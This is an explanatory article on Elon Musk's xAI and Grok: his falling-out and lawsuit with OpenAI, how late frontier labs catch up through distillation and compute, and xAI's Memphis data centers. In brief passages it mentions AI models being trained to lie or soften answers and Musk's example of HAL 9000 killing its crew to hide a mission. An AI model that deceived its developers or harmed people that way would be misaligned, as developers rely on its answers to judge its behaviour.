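# Elon Musk's xAI and Grok as a bet against OpenAI and Google, and how other new frontier AI labs have fared

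## What is xAI, and why did Musk start it?

xAI is an American artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk, who also runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, founded in March 2023. It makes Grok, a family of AI models and the chatbot built on them. SpaceX bought the company in February 2026, and it has since taken the names SpaceXAI (July 2026) and SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI (October 2026). Musk set it up to compete with OpenAI and Google in building frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the best capability available at the time. A company that trains its own frontier models is a frontier lab.

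Most of the work of making such a model is training. In the first and largest stage, pretraining, a neural network (in effect a very large set of adjustable numbers) processes trillions of words of text, along with images and other data, and learns to predict what comes next. Each wrong guess leads to a small correction of the numbers. The resulting model contains a great deal of information but is a poor assistant, because it may respond to a question with more questions. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts answers or whole tasks, people or automatic checks score the attempts, and further training makes high-scoring behavior more likely.

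The company then deploys the model, offering it to users through a chatbot, an app or a paid connection for software developers. It usually adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. Changing the system prompt can alter a chatbot's tone or apparent opinions within minutes, without retraining, which matters a good deal in Grok's history.

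All of this takes compute, the processing power used to train and run models. It is measured in chips, arithmetic operations or megawatts of electricity, and is usually a frontier lab's largest expense. A lab that starts late can save some compute through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Musk testified in 2026 that xAI had "partly" done this with OpenAI's models. A late starter can also build on an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, but in early 2023 the strongest models were available only for use, without access to their parameters.

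Three labs led the field when xAI began. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, and two months later Microsoft agreed to invest a further $10 billion in OpenAI. GPT-4, a much stronger OpenAI model, came out on March 14, 2023. Google had invented much of the underlying technique and owned DeepMind, the London lab led by Demis Hassabis, but it had no comparable public product when ChatGPT appeared, and it opened its chatbot Bard to users only on March 21. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded in 2021, released its first Claude model on the same day as GPT-4. xAI had been registered in Nevada five days before those two releases and still consisted of little more than that registration.

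### OpenAI, the first attempt

Musk had made a similar bet before, when he helped start OpenAI. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. Altman thought the answer was almost certainly no, and if AI was coming anyway, he wanted "someone other than Google" to develop it first. Musk readily agreed. In a 2016 email that appears in Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*, he wrote that DeepMind, which Google owned, was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won.

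The record of those years is unusually detailed because Musk later sued OpenAI and both sides had to hand over their correspondence. Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, a federal judge in Oakland, California, set out the largely undisputed facts in a January 2026 ruling (*Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, FindLaw). Musk, Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015, with Musk and Altman as co-chairs. They had concluded that a company other than Google should develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning, loosely, AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. They pledged that the technology would benefit the public, said they would seek to open-source it, and ruled out organizing the venture for anyone's private gain.

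Funding was a problem for OpenAI from the start. Altman and Brockman planned to raise $100 million. Fortune (2024), citing emails that OpenAI had published, reported that Musk objected that this would sound "hopeless" beside the spending of Google or Facebook, told them to announce $1 billion, and promised to cover whatever others did not. OpenAI received far less. Musk gave about $38 million by the court's figure, including $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017 and $12.7 million for office rent. In a motion asking the court to end the case before trial, OpenAI (2025) said it received about $133 million in charitable contributions from all donors between 2016 and 2020.

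By 2017 OpenAI's founders agreed that AGI would take more capital than donors could supply, but not on who would control the company that raised it. Musk wanted to be chief executive as well as a major shareholder. In an email quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*, Sutskever and Brockman told him that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", and that he had shown in the negotiation how much such control mattered to him, despite saying otherwise. In the same email, which Tech Emails includes in an archive of the trial exhibits, Sutskever told Musk that the others shared his fear of an "AGI dictatorship" under Hassabis, and that for this reason they did not want to build a structure in which Musk could become the dictator.

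Musk answered on September 20, 2017 with an ultimatum. The others could leave and start something themselves or continue OpenAI as a nonprofit, and he would stop funding it until they committed themselves. Altman replied the next day that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit. Brockman gave similar assurances, but his private notes from that November, which Gonzalez Rogers quoted at length, show that he was ambivalent at best. He wrote that he could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they became a business three months later "then it was a lie", and that converting without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". A few days later, under the heading "our plan", he wrote that it would be nice to be making the billions.

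These notes are the best evidence for Musk's later claim that his co-founders deceived him. The best evidence against it is that Musk was himself open to commercial funding. While insisting that OpenAI remain philanthropic, he proposed that it "attach to Tesla as its cash cow", which would have put it under a company he ran. Both sides had concluded that a pure charity could not pay for AGI, and each preferred a funding arrangement that left it in control of OpenAI.

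Musk resigned from OpenAI's board in February 2018, publicly citing a possible conflict with Tesla's own AI work. That December he emailed his former colleagues that OpenAI's chance of being relevant was 0% and that humanity's future was, unfortunately, "in the hands of Demis". In the version of the email that OpenAI published in 2024, he added that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that the work needed billions a year immediately. He was wrong about OpenAI's chances, but largely because it followed his advice and raised billions. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in January 2023. Musk later returned to the field on the same premise, that a challenger needs billions to compete.

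### The pause letter and the launch

Musk incorporated xAI on March 9, 2023 as a public-benefit corporation, a status it had dropped by May 2024. He also signed an open letter published on March 22 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology. The letter called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not. In April he told the television host Tucker Carlson that he would start TruthGPT, a rival to OpenAI and Google. On July 12 he announced xAI, with a team of 11 researchers under Igor Babuschkin, formerly of DeepMind. All 11 had left by the end of March 2026.

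Musk put safety first among his reasons for starting xAI. He told Carlson that an AI that tries to understand the universe would be unlikely to wipe out humanity, because people are an interesting part of the universe. He wanted xAI's models to be "maximally truth-seeking", and he objected to politically correct AI on the same grounds. He thought OpenAI was training its models to lie, by which he meant teaching them to avoid or soften answers for political reasons, and in July 2023 he called a politically correct AI "incredibly dangerous". His example was HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which Musk believes kills members of its crew because its makers ordered it to hide the mission's purpose from them.

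Part of this argument is sound. Developers rely partly on a model's own answers to check what it can do and how it will behave, so training that rewards deception is dangerous for reasons unrelated to politics. The claim that a truth-seeking AI would be benevolent is much weaker, because it could be curious about people without caring about their welfare. Biologists find mice interesting but still harm them in experiments. Also, nobody in 2023 knew how to give a model curiosity as a lasting goal. A lab could reward answers that its raters or automatic checks judged to be true, but on contested political questions, this meant that someone at the company had to decide what was true.

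Musk also had an older reason, which was his distrust of the incumbents. He has often told the story of an argument in which Larry Page, Google's co-founder, called him a "speciesist" for putting humans ahead of digital minds. His suspicion of OpenAI was public by September 2020, when Microsoft took an exclusive license to its GPT-3 model and Musk commented that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". In 2015, Altman had reasoned that someone other than Google should get to advanced AI first. By 2023, Musk was applying the same reasoning to OpenAI as well as Google, and he told Carlson that he wanted to offer a third option.

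At a start-up event in 2025, Musk also said that he had put off working on AI until he realized it would happen with or without him. He could either watch or take part, and he preferred to take part.

Within the same two weeks, Musk founded xAI and signed a letter calling for a six-month pause on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. He did not break the letter's terms, since Grok-1, which xAI released in November 2023, was weaker than GPT-4 on xAI's own published tests. It was also consistent to want everyone to stop while preparing to compete if they didn't, as governments do when they propose arms treaties and build weapons at the same time. But the pause would have helped a new lab like xAI by holding OpenAI at GPT-4's level while the newcomer hired staff, bought chips and caught up. Musk signed without announcing that he had just registered xAI.

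In a live audio event on Twitter two days after the July launch, Musk said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that this did not seem realistic, so xAI would try to build it in a good way. He later wrote that he had expected the pause letter to be futile and had signed it to put his recommendation on record. This explanation makes his signature consistent with starting xAI. But he gave up nothing by signing an appeal he expected to fail, so the signature is poor evidence of what he would do if a pause were possible.

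Others have seen xAI as a business venture or as the product of a quarrel. OpenAI's lawyers called Musk a "frustrated commercial competitor" in their motion, and Altman accused him of trying to hobble OpenAI to benefit his own AI company, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The trial exhibits show the personal side. In one text, Musk told Altman that he was disturbed to see OpenAI valued at $20 billion, and called it "a bait and switch". In February 2023, less than three weeks before Musk incorporated xAI, Altman wrote to him about how much his public attacks on OpenAI hurt. Musk's later dealings with OpenAI are more informative about his motives than the timing of the launch, which cannot settle which one mattered more, because ChatGPT's success gave him more reason to fear OpenAI and to resent it, and also showed that there was money to be made.

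### Musk v. Altman

Musk first sued OpenAI in a California state court on February 29, 2024. He withdrew that case in June, the day before a hearing on OpenAI's request to dismiss it, and sued again in federal court in August. xAI was also a plaintiff in the federal case. The complaint grew to 26 claims, of which Gonzalez Rogers dismissed 13 at the outset. Some of those were claims that one business brings against another, such as antitrust and false advertising. In the core of the case that survived, Musk said he had donated to a charity on the understanding that it would stay nonprofit and open-source, and that Altman and Brockman had turned it into a closed company and enriched themselves.

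In November 2024 Musk asked the court to block OpenAI's planned conversion to an ordinary for-profit structure while the case went on. At a hearing in February 2025, Judge Gonzalez Rogers called the dispute "billionaires vs. billionaires" and asked why anyone would put tens of millions of dollars into an organization without a written contract. Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff replied that the relationship had been "built on trust", according to Fortune (2025). Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reports that she refused the injunction in March but offered an early trial, which Toberoff accepted.

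Musk tried to buy OpenAI between the hearing and the ruling. On February 10, 2025, xAI and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for the assets of the nonprofit that controlled it. Altman refused the same day, mockingly offering to buy Twitter for $9.74 billion, and OpenAI's board unanimously rejected the bid that week.

Even a rejected bid could make OpenAI's conversion more expensive. OpenAI had to compensate its nonprofit for giving up control, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware could use an outside offer as a starting point for judging whether the compensation was fair. Musk's lawyers told the court that he would withdraw the bid if OpenAI abandoned the conversion. In April OpenAI countersued, alleging that Musk was using bad-faith tactics to slow it down for his own benefit. When it finally restructured in October 2025, the nonprofit kept 26% of the new company,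 a stake that OpenAI valued at about $130 billion. A commercial motive fits the bid well, since success would have let xAI absorb its main rival and even failure threatened to raise that rival's costs. It is harder to square with Musk's request before the trial that any damages go to OpenAI's nonprofit instead of to him.

OpenAI tried to avoid a trial partly by arguing that Musk had never donated to it and so had no standing to enforce any terms. Much of his money had passed through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a sponsoring charity that takes legal ownership of the money while the donor gets an immediate tax deduction. Gonzalez Rogers rejected the argument because Musk had advised the funds to pay OpenAI and they had done so, and because a contrary rule would leave many charitable gifts with little enforcement. She also found that a jury could read Brockman's notes as showing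 an intent to deceive. Her order of January 15, 2026 sent the claims of fraud, constructive fraud, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment to trial but narrowed the case against Microsoft, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Microsoft fail to scuttle Musk's US claims over for-profit conversion* (2026). OpenAI called the suit baseless and part of a pattern of harassment, in a statement reported in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*.

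Jury selection began on April 27. Musk testified for three days. The judge excluded the question of whether AI threatens human survival. The two remaining claims were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. Musk wanted the defendants to give the nonprofit up to $150 billion, Altman and Brockman to be removed from their posts, and the for-profit company to be unwound, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). The Decoder (2026) put the sum at $134 billion.

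The outcome depended on whether Musk had sued in time. The charitable-trust claim had a three-year limit, so his August 2024 suit was too late if he knew, or should have known, of the breach before August 2021. Musk said that the breach was not complete, or that he was not aware of it, until Microsoft's 2023 investment removed the caps on investors' profits. OpenAI replied that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that it had set up its for-profit arm in 2019, the Daily Journal reported.

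The documents favored OpenAI on this. Altman had sent Musk a term sheet for the for-profit arm in August 2018 and a draft of the public announcement in March 2019. Musk answered neither, though after the announcement he asked Altman to make explicit that Musk had no financial interest in the new entity. Musk also remarked publicly on Microsoft's capture of OpenAI eleven months before the cutoff. In Musk's favor, the judge had found no evidence that Altman told him how high the profit cap was (above $250 billion for the whole for-profit arm) or that OpenAI had moved substantially all of its intellectual property out of the nonprofit. Musk could therefore have known that the for-profit arm existed without knowing how much had been transferred to it.

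On May 18, 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, all nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the case, Michigan Public (2026) reported. She said she had been ready "to dismiss on the spot" because so much evidence supported the finding, according to Fortune (2026). The jury answered only the questions about timing, so no court has decided whether OpenAI's leaders broke a promise to Musk. The emails and notes remain the best evidence on that question.

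Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* reports that Musk called the judge a "terrible activist" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, because he believed the result set a precedent for looting charities. His prospects look poor because appeals courts seldom overturn a jury and a trial judge who agree on a question of fact, such as when he should have known of the breach.

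The verdict also left open a charge that bears directly on why xAI exists. OpenAI had argued that Musk tried to hire away its employees for a rival AI business. It pleaded "unclean hands", the doctrine that a plaintiff who has behaved badly in the same matter should not get the court's help. The jurors never reached that defense because they decided the case on timing, as Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explains. xAI made a similar complaint against OpenAI in a separate suit, accusing it of poaching engineers to get xAI's trade secrets. A San Francisco judge dismissed that case in June 2026, finding that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer to steal them, according to South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). In August xAI asked the Ninth Circuit to revive it, as reported in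 MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026).

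## How can a new lab catch up with established ones?

xAI started seven years after OpenAI and about thirteen after DeepMind. A lab in that position can skip much of its rivals' history, because a good deal of what they paid to find out is cheap or free for those who come later. But its rivals keep moving, and each year they have more revenue, more users and more knowledge that they haven't published. The case for entering late depends on how fast a newcomer can close the gap, and on how much its backers can recover if it fails.

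### What a follower gets cheaply

Once a lab has shown that a method works, others can copy it without exploring the dead ends. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, describes two cases. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before answering), several labs followed within months, some using several times less compute.

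Staff who change labs bring details that papers leave out, so Babuschkin's experience at DeepMind helped xAI. Companies have trouble stopping employees from taking this knowledge to rivals, as xAI found when a judge dismissed its trade-secret suit against OpenAI. But the labs that pay most tend to have an advantage in hiring. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at the Chinese lab DeepSeek.

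A newcomer can also buy the same chips as its rivals, unless export controls prevent it, as they do for Chinese labs, but buying enough of them is difficult. The largest cloud companies' capital spending has quadrupled since GPT-4's release, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), so matching the leaders' compute costs far more than it did when Musk registered xAI.

The training compute needed to reach any fixed level of capability, on the other hand, falls quickly. Epoch AI publishes estimates of models' training compute and their scores on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of benchmarks into one scale. GPT-5 scores 150 on it.

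| Model | Developer | Release | Index score | Training compute (trillion trillion operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 126 | 21 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | February 2025 | 142 | 33 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 147 | 500 (speculative) |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 150 | 66 (speculative) |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | 148 | 5.8 |

Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from a Chinese company, outscored the original GPT-4 by 22 points with little more than a quarter of its training compute. It also came within two points of GPT-5, less than six months after GPT-5's release, with about an eleventh of the compute. The largest training runs kept growing, and Grok 4's used roughly 24 times as much compute as GPT-4's. Kimi K2.5 matched Grok 4 with about 1% of its compute, but that gap probably reflects xAI's inefficiency more than general progress,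 since GPT-5 beat Grok 4 a month after Grok 4's release with an eighth of the compute (if the speculative estimates are right). These figures also exclude the experiments labs run before a training run, which use most of their compute.

Some of the savings probably come from distillation. The follower sends a stronger model many questions, collects the answers, often with the reasoning behind them, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Epoch AI examined the smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from R1. One with 7 billion parameters, a fifth of the number R1 uses at a time, scored 93% on a set of competition mathematics problems, close to R1's 97%. On graduate-level science questions it scored only 49%, against R1's 72%. So distillation can transfer a narrow skill with very little compute, but it transfers broad ability much less well. From several kinds of patchy evidence, Epoch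 AI guesses that distillation reduces the compute a follower needs several-fold, but less than tenfold. The follower still has to run its own reinforcement learning to get strong reasoning across many kinds of task, and it can't distill a model that its owner keeps private.

### What Musk said about distillation

On April 30, 2026, OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt asked Musk under cross-examination whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's models. Musk replied that AI companies generally do. When Savitt took this as a yes, Musk answered "Partly", according to WIRED's *Elon Musk Seemingly Admits xAI Has Used OpenAI’s Models*. Musk later told the court it was "standard practice to use other AIs to validate your AI", according to a Reuters account quoted by TechRound.

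Musk's testimony is good evidence that xAI trained on OpenAI's output to some extent, because he had nothing to gain by admitting it. He did not say how much, when, or for which version of Grok, so the testimony doesn't establish whether distillation saved xAI a few weeks or a year. His remark about validation makes the extent harder to judge. Having ChatGPT grade Grok's answers and then training on the ones it rates highly is a weak form of distillation, but only comparing the two models' test scores is not distillation.

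Musk's claim about the rest of the industry deserves less weight, because he had an obvious interest in making the practice sound normal and has no direct view of how Google or Anthropic train their models. But tech workers widely assumed that American labs distilled each other's models, according to TechCrunch's report *Elon Musk testifies that xAI trained Grok on OpenAI models*, although the public argument had been about Chinese firms. According to Brookings' *Why Washington fears China’s open-source AI* (2026), Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, and American AI companies want Washington to regulate the practice. If Musk is right, some of the companies seeking regulation also distill each other's models.

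Particle News reports that OpenAI's terms forbid customers to build competing models from its outputs, but that the legality of this practice, known as distillation, is unsettled. Suppliers can also cut off access without waiting for a court to rule. Anthropic has cut off rivals including xAI from its coding tools. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor, a coding company that SpaceX had just bought, citing its experience of Musk's companies "violating contracts". It lifted the restriction on December 2.

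### What the leader keeps

An established lab learns from its users' conversations where a model fails and what people want from it. It can offer them each new model as soon as it is ready, and their payments help fund the next one. A newcomer has to build or buy such an audience. xAI had an unusual shortcut because Musk already owned Twitter, now X, which xAI acquired in March 2025.

The leader also keeps its best methods secret for as long as it can. Even if a follower could work out those methods on the day a model came out, it would still need perhaps three months to train its own version, and the leader would get further ahead in that time. A rich lab can also copy poorer ones by reading their papers, hiring their researchers, and inspecting any open-weight models they release.

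According to Epoch AI's analysis, compute matters most. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. More compute lets a lab train larger models and run more experiments, which is how labs find new methods. Some of the most important methods also bring bigger savings at larger scale. The most notable advances of recent years, including reasoning models, came from labs with plenty of compute, though scarcity might push a poorer lab to take risks that a richer one avoids. Epoch AI concludes that a lab with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably can't catch up, though it can stay close. This explains why Musk sought chips and money on the same scale as the leaders. Grok 4's record in the table suggests that compute on that scale was not enough to put xAI ahead.

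### How far behind is a few months?

The usual way to measure how far a lab is behind is capability lag, the time between a leading lab reaching a level of performance and a follower matching it. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates this lag from the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, scored 51, which a closed model had first reached 3.4 months earlier. But by then the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, was at 60. The lag in months is therefore a poor measure of how far the leaders have advanced since they were at the follower's level.

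Measured lags behind the frontier are short. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the closed frontier in October 2025 and four months behind in early 2026. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. Grok's lag has varied a good deal between models.

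Such figures may understate how far behind followers are. The four-month lag corresponded to 8 points on Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI calculates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, and at that rate 8 points would take about seven months. The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put open models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions a lab can't see in advance. Public tests are easier to train for, deliberately or by accident, and distilled models may be especially likely to do well on familiar benchmarks and worse elsewhere.

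A lag in months can be turned into a rough gap in ability. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, in the time it takes a human expert, that the model is predicted to complete half the time, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated that time horizons, mostly on software tasks, were doubling about every 3.6 months. If a follower stays L months behind on that trend, the leader's horizon is longer by a factor of

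2^(L/3.6).

With task horizons doubling every 3.6 months, a lab six months behind the leader trails by a factor of 2^(6/3.6), or about 3.2. When the leader can do 24-hour tasks, the follower can do tasks of about seven and a half hours. A four-month lag means a factor of 2.2, and a one-year lag means a factor of 10. If horizons were doubling every seven months instead, a six-month lag would mean a factor of only 1.8, so the same delay leaves a lab further behind when the field moves faster.

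The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with more allowance for error in the human completion times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%. A 10% change would put the six-month growth factor between about 2.9 and 3.6. But a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The statistician Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

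It is also unclear how well these tasks represent ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared benchmark-based horizons at 80% reliability with figures from inside OpenAI and Google, and found the benchmark-based ones 33 and 41 times as long. If the benchmarks exaggerate two labs' horizons equally, the ratio between them might still be right, but the horizons in hours would be too long. According to Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically. In fields such as writing or legal advice, six months could make much less than a threefold difference.

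### Do leads grow or shrink?

The main argument that leads will grow is that AI now helps to build AI. A leader can use its best model for its own research before anyone else has access to it, and so improve the next model sooner. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and METR's guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If a leader moved at double speed while a follower kept to the old pace, a six-month gap would grow to twelve months after half a year, measured in months of progress at the old rate. The lab with the better model can also sell more and use the revenue to buy more compute, which adds to its lead.

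Followers can pay to use the leaders' released models to speed up their own research, so a leader's advantage in AI-assisted research comes only from the gap between its internal model and the one it sells. That gap grows if labs hold back their strongest models, which would also stop followers from training on those models' outputs (distillation).

But some leads have disappeared quickly. In May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that ten weeks later Moonshot released a model that rivaled the leading American ones on key benchmarks. Shayne Longpre, an AI policy researcher at MIT, told Fast Company Middle East that "the moat is shrinking", and pointed to how much progress now comes after pretraining, from reinforcement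 learning and giving models more time to think. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* argues that every advance at the frontier gives followers a better model to distill from, and that enforcement will make this slower and more expensive but won't end it. The mechanism it describes is real, though Sequoia invests in AI companies.

The Moonshot release is weaker evidence than it looks, because Amodei was talking about hacking and the benchmarks mostly measured other skills. When Epoch AI measured cyber skills that October, the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind, which is within his range. The longer record doesn't clearly support either side's prediction. The lag grew only from three months to four, too little to show a runaway lead, but no Chinese model has taken first place on Epoch AI's index since 2023. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance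 gap*, calls the situation an equilibrium of "perpetual catch-up". If AI-assisted research starts to separate the labs, the gap will probably appear first in private benchmarks and in cyber skills, where followers already do worst.

### What odds does a backer need?

A newcomer might expect to fail and still be worth funding. Let C be the total cost of the lab, V its value if it succeeds and S what its backers can recover if it fails. With a chance of success p, they expect to get back pV + (1 − p)S. They break even when this equals C, which gives

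p = (C − S) / (V − S).

Suppose a lab costs $20 billion and would be worth $250 billion if it succeeded. If failure leaves nothing, its backers need an 8% chance of success to break even on average. If they can recover $10 billion after a failure, they need a chance of about 4% (10/240). If they could recover the full $20 billion, they would risk nothing by trying.

A frontier lab that fails to catch up still has more to sell or lease than a drug company whose only compound fails in trials. Any AI company can use a data center full of recent chips, and xAI has leased some of its capacity to competitors. Epoch AI estimates that demand for AI output has been growing much faster than the supply of computing to produce it. This keeps up the price of older chips. The staff are valuable too. In a license-and-hire deal, a large company hires a start-up's leaders and licenses its technology without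 buying the company. Investors can get much of their money back this way, even if the lab never produced a leading model.

This protection is least reliable in a general slump. Rivals will want a lab's chips and researchers if it fails because its own models are poor, but if it fails because demand for AI has collapsed, every other lab will be selling at the same time. The protection also weakens as the cost of staying at the frontier keeps rising. If the lab in the example costs 60 instead of 20 and still recovers 10, it needs a 21% chance of success.

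The formula also treats the money as a single payment, whereas backers pay in stages and can stop. Suppose a lab spends 5 first, and half of such labs then prove hopeless and close. The average cost falls from 20 to 12.5, and the break-even chance with nothing recovered falls from 8% to 5%. Several labs may also succeed at once, and competition would then lower prices and make each lab worth less. If a successful lab were worth 80 and backers recovered 10 from a failed one, the break-even chance at the original cost of 20 would be 14%.

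This calculation leaves out harm to other people. If the lab's products cause expected harm H to people with no stake in it, adding H to C raises the threshold. With H at 20 and S at 10, the lab in the example needs a 12.5% chance of success, three times what its backers require. A full account would also add the benefits to users beyond what they pay, and subtract any part of V that the lab took from rivals. Backers have little financial reason to make these calculations unless courts or regulators make them pay for the harm.

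## How did xAI get its computing power and money so quickly?

A large AI data center usually takes years to plan, build and connect to the power grid. xAI saved most of that time in Memphis, Tennessee, by moving into an empty factory and generating its own electricity, at first without air permits. It raised about $42 billion from investors and lenders. When it needed more money than a start-up could easily raise, Musk merged it into SpaceX.

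### An empty factory in Memphis

xAI was told that a training center for 100,000 chips would take 18 to 24 months. By its own account, which the investment firm BOND reproduces, xAI then took over the project and removed "whatever was unnecessary". It saved the most time by using an existing building. In March 2024, after about a week's thought, Musk chose a 785,000-square-foot factory that the appliance maker Electrolux had opened in 2012 and closed about eight years later. The site had access to a large gas main and was near a wastewater plant. Many residents and city council members first heard of the project in June, around the day the local chamber of commerce announced it.

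NVIDIA (2024), which supplied the chips, says that it and xAI built the facility in 122 days and began training 19 days after the first rack of servers arrived. Published dates for the start of operations run from July to December 2024, mostly because they refer to different stages. Some training began in July, and the December date belongs to the expansion that followed the first full cluster. The best date for that cluster is the start of September. Musk announced on September 2 that all 100,000 chips had come online that weekend, and 122 days before the announcement is May 3. This fits the records of Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects, which show the site powering up in September, four months after the first mobile generators arrived. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives August. The 122 days cover only the work of fitting out an existing building, so they can't be fairly compared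 with the time it takes to build a data center from scratch.

Training one model on 100,000 chips is partly a networking problem. Each chip processes a share of the data, and the chips then combine their corrections before the next step, so one congested link can delay thousands of chips. xAI used an NVIDIA version of Ethernet, the standard technology for connecting computers, that manages congestion and lets one server read another's memory directly. NVIDIA says the network sustained 95% of its maximum data throughput and that standard Ethernet would reach 60% at that scale. NVIDIA was advertising its own product, so the comparison may overstate the advantage.

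Liquid running through plates on the chips cools the servers. Early estimates put the site's water demand at millions of gallons a day, and xAI planned an $80 million recycling plant so it could use treated wastewater. About three months after the first 100,000 chips came online, xAI said it had doubled that number. By June 2025 the site held 150,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, 50,000 of the later H200s and 30,000 of the newer GB200s.

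### Colossus 2

xAI bought a second Memphis building, a warehouse of nearly a million square feet, on March 7, 2025. The Decoder's *Semianalysis says Colossus 2 puts xAI ahead of Meta and Anthropic* reports that within six months it had installed enough cooling for about 200 megawatts of chips. Epoch AI has followed the site since then through satellite images and company filings. It measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the peak performance of a single H100, and size in IT power, the electricity available to the computing hardware alone. The figures below come from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, except those for November 2026, which come from a later update of its Epoch AI data center listing.

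| Date | H100-equivalents | IT power (MW) | Estimated capital cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 278,000 | 239 | $9.1 billion |
| April 2026 | 556,000 | 490 | $18.6 billion |
| June 2026 | 1,112,000 | 946 | $35.8 billion |
| November 2026 | 1,475,000 | 1,246 | not given |
| February 2027 (projected) | 1,824,000 | 1,531 | $58.0 billion |

The October 2025 entry corresponds to about 110,000 GB200 chips. xAI added 110,000 of the newer GB300s by April 2026 and at least 220,000 more by June.

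By the November figures, Colossus 2 is the largest known AI data center in the world. Amazon's campus for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, is second at 1,037 megawatts, and the site Oracle runs for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, is third at 824. The order of the first two is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* still ranked New Carlisle ahead of Colossus 2 on November 6, and Epoch AI expects only about 80% of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For Colossus 2, that factor gives a range of about 890 to 1,740 megawatts.

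xAI's lead in building speed is clearer. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that xAI needed six months to reach 200 megawatts, while Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI took around 15 months over comparable sites. The six months refer to installed cooling. Epoch AI dates the first working cluster to October 2025, nearly eight months after land clearing began, which is still about half the usual time.

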